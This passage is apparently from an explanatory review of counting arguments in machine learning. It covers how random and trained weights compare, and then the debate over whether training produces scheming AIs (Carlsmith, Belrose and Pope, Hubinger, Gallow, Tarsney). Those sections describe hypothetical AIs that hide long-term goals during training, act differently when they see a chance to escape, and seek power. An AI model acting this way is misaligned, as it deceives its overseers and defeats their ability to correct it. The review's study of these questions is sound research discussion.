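The gap between random and trained settings was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on both collections, though in one case it widened again between 300 and 600. This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since Peleg and Hein used very few examples and studies that favoured random sampling used more. But the remaining gap is large for anyone who wants to predict errors. With 600 MNIST images, treating all the settings that fit as equally probable gives an expected error rate of 25%, more than twice the trained network's 11.5%. Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with only two possible values per weight differ from those in normal use.

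The shape of the network also matters, and can make a uniform prior over weights useless or excellent for the same task. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that for a small network trained on points arranged in spirals, the most common weight settings without training errors did very well on new points, and better still in deeper networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of reconstructing a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. They proved that as the layers get wider, random weights that fit the measurements become no better at predicting the rest of the table than weights drawn without looking at the measurements. As the number of layers grows, the predictions from random weights that fit become perfect,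 at least in the version without non-linear steps. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

Researchers can't survey every setting of a language model's weights, but they can estimate the volume of similarly behaving settings around one trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights and measure how far they can move in a random direction before the network's predictions change by more than a set amount. They combine many such distances into a volume. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that random starting weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost identically to the trained model.

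That number alone doesn't count against random sampling as a model of training, because any particular outcome can be extremely improbable when there are enough alternatives, as with a long sequence of coin tosses. Comparing networks is more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to do badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting its training data. By the end of training, the second network had a smaller volume around it, as expected if networks that predict well take up more of the space, but for much of training its volume had been larger.

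The volumes are uncertain too. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions can account for nearly all the volume, and random directions almost always miss them. The simplest version of the method therefore typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how close the new estimates are to the truth. Some weights, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, have no effect on behaviour, which makes the ordinary volume infinite, so they had to measure probability under the distribution of the starting weights instead.

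Scherlis and Belrose think training real networks probably doesn't amount to sampling weights in proportion to their starting probability and their fit to the data. They find it more plausible that training reaches each region of good weights about as often as such sampling would, though not each point within a region. They suggest testing this by measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, much as Martiniani and colleagues measured the set of starting positions that led to each packing of discs. The size of that set, measured under the distribution used to draw starting weights, would be almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour.

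## Counting arguments about what trained AI systems will want

For a small network, researchers can compare what training produces with what random weights would produce. Nobody can yet do this for the goals of a highly capable AI system, so some researchers have reasoned from the number of goals such a system could have.

### More ways to scheme

Suppose engineers reward an AI for collecting gold coins in a series of short tasks, and training adjusts its weights until it collects them well. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) distinguishes four kinds of AI that could result. The first wants the coins. The second wants something that nearly always comes with them, such as round gold objects. The third wants the reward itself. The fourth, a schemer, has some long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and collects coins because performing well in training will help it gain power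 later.

The counting argument is that the first three kinds need fairly specific goals, whereas almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, could motivate a schemer. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that perform well, so training will probably produce a schemer. The argument assumes that the AI pursues goals at all, which Carlsmith takes for granted, and that scheming would serve those goals, which he has doubts about.

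The step from "more" to "probably" needs a further premise, and Carlsmith considers two. One is that training is equally likely to produce each individual AI that performs well. This is a claim about the training process, and it would be false if, for example, training tended to remove the extra reasoning that scheming requires. The other, an application of the principle of indifference, is that each of these AIs should get the same credence because nobody knows which of them, if any, training favours. Carlsmith calls an argument that relies on either premise the "strict" counting argument and doesn't rest the case on it.

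A counting argument can ignore how strongly a process selects among the possibilities. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still make cars. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of training can halve the possibilities, 100 steps could overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But the steps would have to favour non-schemers. If training rewards collecting coins, and both kinds of system collect them equally well, they would have to differ in some other way that affects training. Carlsmith thinks the resources a schemer uses for extra reasoning might be such a difference.

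### The same argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to whether trained networks generalise, where the answer is known. A network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training examples can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so the counting argument implies that training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new questions.

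Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers below 10,000 from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the examples would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, far fewer than trained networks do.

Networks can also represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for wrong answers on a second set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%.

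This is strong evidence that training doesn't sample evenly from the functions that fit the data, as the experiments with simple and complex functions also found. It refutes the strict argument if "each individual AI" means each function. It doesn't settle whether counting something other than functions would work better.

Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference in general, because of paradoxes like the cube factory. They consider a defence based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that the principle applies only to variables that explain the others. If an AI stored its goal in a separate component, and that goal explained its behaviour, a defender could treat goals as equiprobable without treating behaviours that way. The comparison with memorising would then fail. Belrose and Pope answer that an AI's "goal" is only a summary of how it behaves, and that training is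 unlikely to produce a separate goal component because such flexibility uses a lot of resources.

Researchers could investigate this by looking for a part of a network that they can alter to change what the AI pursues without changing its skills. But finding such a part wouldn't mean that its possible contents were equally probable, because training would have shaped them too.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument can't justify such a low figure, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers and provides no evidence against them. Belrose and Pope do offer some direct evidence. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. Experimenters could test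 this claim about the training process by training many networks on data that fit both a steady policy and one that changes its behaviour in response to a rare cue, then counting how often each appears.

### Counting programs or weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose version of the counting argument Carlsmith discusses, replied that the comparison with memorising relies on counting the wrong things. Hubinger argued that we should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, and that many more of these compute a simple function than a complex one.

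In the addition example, storing 992 answers separately takes about 14,000 bits. Suppose a program that can add takes 1,000 bits. If all programs of some fixed length, longer than either of these, are equally probable, the adding program leaves 13,000 more bits free to take any value than the stored answers do, so it has about 2^13,000 times as many versions. A count of programs therefore predicts that the network will generalise.

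The implications of this count for schemers are less clear. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post argued that a program with the goal "helpfulness" has to specify that goal, while a schemer's program can leave its goal unspecified. Suppose the AI's knowledge of the world includes 10,000 concepts, any of which could be its goal. Specifying one takes about 13 bits, so leaving the choice open multiplies the number of programs by about 10,000. But if a schemer needs more than 13 extra bits of code to work out when to hide its goal and when to act on it, non-schemers are more numerous.

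Carlsmith also doubts that simpler goals give schemers much of an advantage. By a rough calculation, a concept like honesty takes up at most a millionth of a very large model's capacity, and every capable AI would need to understand such concepts anyway. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of having to do extra reasoning is probably larger. The commenter answered that a sufficiently capable AI must already be able to plan and deceive, so most of the code would be there whether it schemed or not. They therefore disagree about how much a capable planner would have to add to scheme, which nobody has measured.

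Hubinger's count supports a prediction only if training produces programs roughly in proportion to the number of weight settings that compute them. Comparisons of random and trained weights, such as the one by Pakman and colleagues, provide direct evidence on whether it does.

Another approach is to compare two particular solutions without counting all the alternatives. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple solution that does something its designers didn't intend and a more complex one that does what they wanted. In Bayesian inference, after n examples, the negative logarithm of a solution's weight is approximately

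ℓn + λ ln n,

where ℓ is its average error on the training data, measured by a logarithmic penalty, and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower total is more probable. Suppose the simple solution's average error is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 5. It is then more probable until there are about 4,200 examples, after which the accurate solution overtakes it.

If a schemer and a non-schemer perform equally well, the first term is the same for both, and the one with the lower λ is more probable however many examples there are. Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network, so if they had one of each, they could estimate which is more probable under this theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian inference makes most probable.

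### A rough count when nothing better is known

Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser argument, which Carlsmith calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still perform well, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial credence. An AI might also perform well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith takes this less seriously because it is a single goal. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability that AIs capable of scheming and trained by standard methods will scheme is about 25%, based on gut judgment rather than any count.

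Belrose and Pope object that the hazy version still relies on indifference, now applied to an ill-defined set of "ways", and that it would have led people to expect networks to memorise. Carlsmith replies that this expectation might have been reasonable before anyone had the evidence. If Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be strange for someone who didn't know his tastes to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food.

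The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally probable and 33% if every cuisine is. The hazy argument requires only a substantial probability, and both lists give one. For AI systems, equal credence in Carlsmith's four kinds gives schemers a probability of 1/4, and equal credence in "schemer" and "non-schemer" gives 1/2. The hazy argument is therefore less sensitive to the choice of list than the strict one, but it still depends on that choice, because dividing the non-schemers into 99 kinds and keeping schemers as one would give schemers a probability of 1%.

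Carlsmith also disputes how much the evidence about memorising should change our minds. Suppose that last week Bob played golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. We would have been wrong to predict his leisure by counting venues, but we would have learned little about his taste in food. Similarly, networks' ability to generalise is evidence against schemers only if the networks that generalise have some property that schemers lack. Simplicity is one candidate, but whether schemers are simpler is disputed. A schemer also needn't resemble a network that memorises, since it could pursue the same goal during training and afterwards.

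The hazy argument is about what to believe in a particular state of ignorance. Learning how often training produces schemers would replace the earlier credence without showing that it was unreasonable. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh the count. His remaining disagreement with Belrose and Pope is partly about how much of that evidence already exists.

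### Are friendly goals rare on every list?

The dispute resumed in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, with a post that compared choosing a goal to choosing a chord in Bertrand's paradox. Its author argued that "random goal" has no definite meaning until someone describes how training produces goals, and that the apparent share of dangerous goals depends on how we describe the possibilities.

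A reader accepted that there are many ways to spread probability over goals, but argued that almost all of them give friendly goals only a tiny share, and that making such goals probable would require building a lot of specific information into the weighting. The author answered that this was another counting argument, because it assumes that the possible weightings are roughly equally likely, just as the original argument does for goals.

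The rejoinder has some force, because a conclusion that holds under many different weightings doesn't depend on choosing the right one. This is why predictions about gases can hold even when the probabilities are far from equal. But training can depart from equal probabilities much further than a modest reweighting would. If all functions are equally probable, the odds against one that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly are about 10^301 to 1, and training routinely produces networks that do this. Training data written by people also contain much specific information about what people want. We can't determine by counting goals whether training makes an AI share those wants or only know about them.

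The post's author made a similar point about animals. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

By the end, the two sides agreed that counts provide some evidence but that the details of training matter more. In the reader's illustration, which used invented numbers, the probability that a superintelligent network is friendly was one in 10^9999 for a random network, about 20% after initial training, and perhaps 50% after further training. Both sides were discussing what to believe, but almost all of the change in the reader's probability came from assumptions about the training process. Studies of how goals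 change at each stage of training could test those assumptions.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to creationist arguments against evolution. Creationists calculate that the chance of a working protein forming at random is about one in 10^77 and conclude that proteins couldn't have evolved. But natural selection keeps small improvements, so evolution doesn't have to find a protein in one step. Working proteins also tend to resemble other working proteins. The ones that detect red and green light in human eyes are about 96% similar, so it is much easier to get one from the other than to make either from scratch.

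Gyges finds the same mistake in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky has emphasised that a trillion bits could specify 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible minds. Gyges replies that engineers start from existing systems and human data, and can study each system before building the next, rather than drawing minds at random from this set. Gyges thinks the claim that dangerous minds are nearly inevitable depends on the count, though some readers take Yudkowsky to be saying only that such minds are possible.

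The comparison with proteins works well against an argument that starts from all possible minds, but less well against Carlsmith's, which covers only AIs that already perform well in training. Natural selection explains why proteins work because it favours the ones that do, but rewarding performance doesn't explain why an AI would lack hidden goals if AIs with and without them perform equally well. Gyges's point about starting from human data is more relevant, because it suggests that training might favour some goals over others that would earn the same reward. Researchers could test this by varying the data or the starting network and checking whether the resulting goals change as predicted.

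### Desires drawn at random

Other researchers ask what an AI would do if it had random goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an AI with almost any final goal would probably seek survival and resources, since these are useful for many purposes. Gallow tests this idea in *Instrumental Divergence* on an imaginary superintelligent AI, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about.

Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving each possible world a number that measures how much Sia would like it. The probabilities for these numbers aren't literally uniform, but they meet three conditions:

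- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Numbers above and below that expected value are equally probable, by the same margin.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

Under these conditions, if Sia chooses rationally between any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, it would be as likely to shut down as to continue running.

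With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one option leads to a known world, while each of two others leads to one of four equally probable worlds, with no world appearing twice. If the values of these worlds follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the certain option with a probability of about 40% and each of the others with about 30%. The value of an uncertain option is an average over four worlds, so good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. The value of the certain option is more often extreme, so that option is more often the best and also more often the worst.

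Gallow finds two other tendencies, to keep the same desires and to choose options that leave more choices open later, but no general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence. Gallow concludes that the results at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

The third condition is hard to accept as a description of real desires. It implies that if we learned Sia would love a world with a million paperclips, we would still know nothing more about how it would feel about a world with a million and one. Gallow responded to critics by defending the distribution as the most natural way to interpret the claim under examination, and asked what distribution they would use instead.

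Even two uniform distributions over rewards can give different probabilities for the same action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent with three courses of action. If every combination of rewards of 0 and 1 is equally probable, the agent takes the first course with a probability of 10/24, or about 42%. If each reward is instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability is (3 − γ)/6, where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. For γ = 0.9, this is 35%.

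Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, allows any probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of values to them, and excludes an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose an AI can either keep outcomes A and B open or settle for C. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that it keeps A and B open is 2/3. But this probability still depends on how we list the outcomes, and it falls to 1/2 if we describe A and B as a single outcome.

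Gallow and Tarsney describe what to expect if we know nothing about an AI's goals. Evidence about training can show that their theorems' assumptions don't fit a particular AI, though it can't refute the theorems themselves. For example, Gallow accepts as a fair concern that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets it aside.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that AIs would tend to seek power, but concludes that the claim may not predict much. Without knowing something about an AI's goals, we often can't say which of its options would give it more power. The prediction is more useful for an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted.
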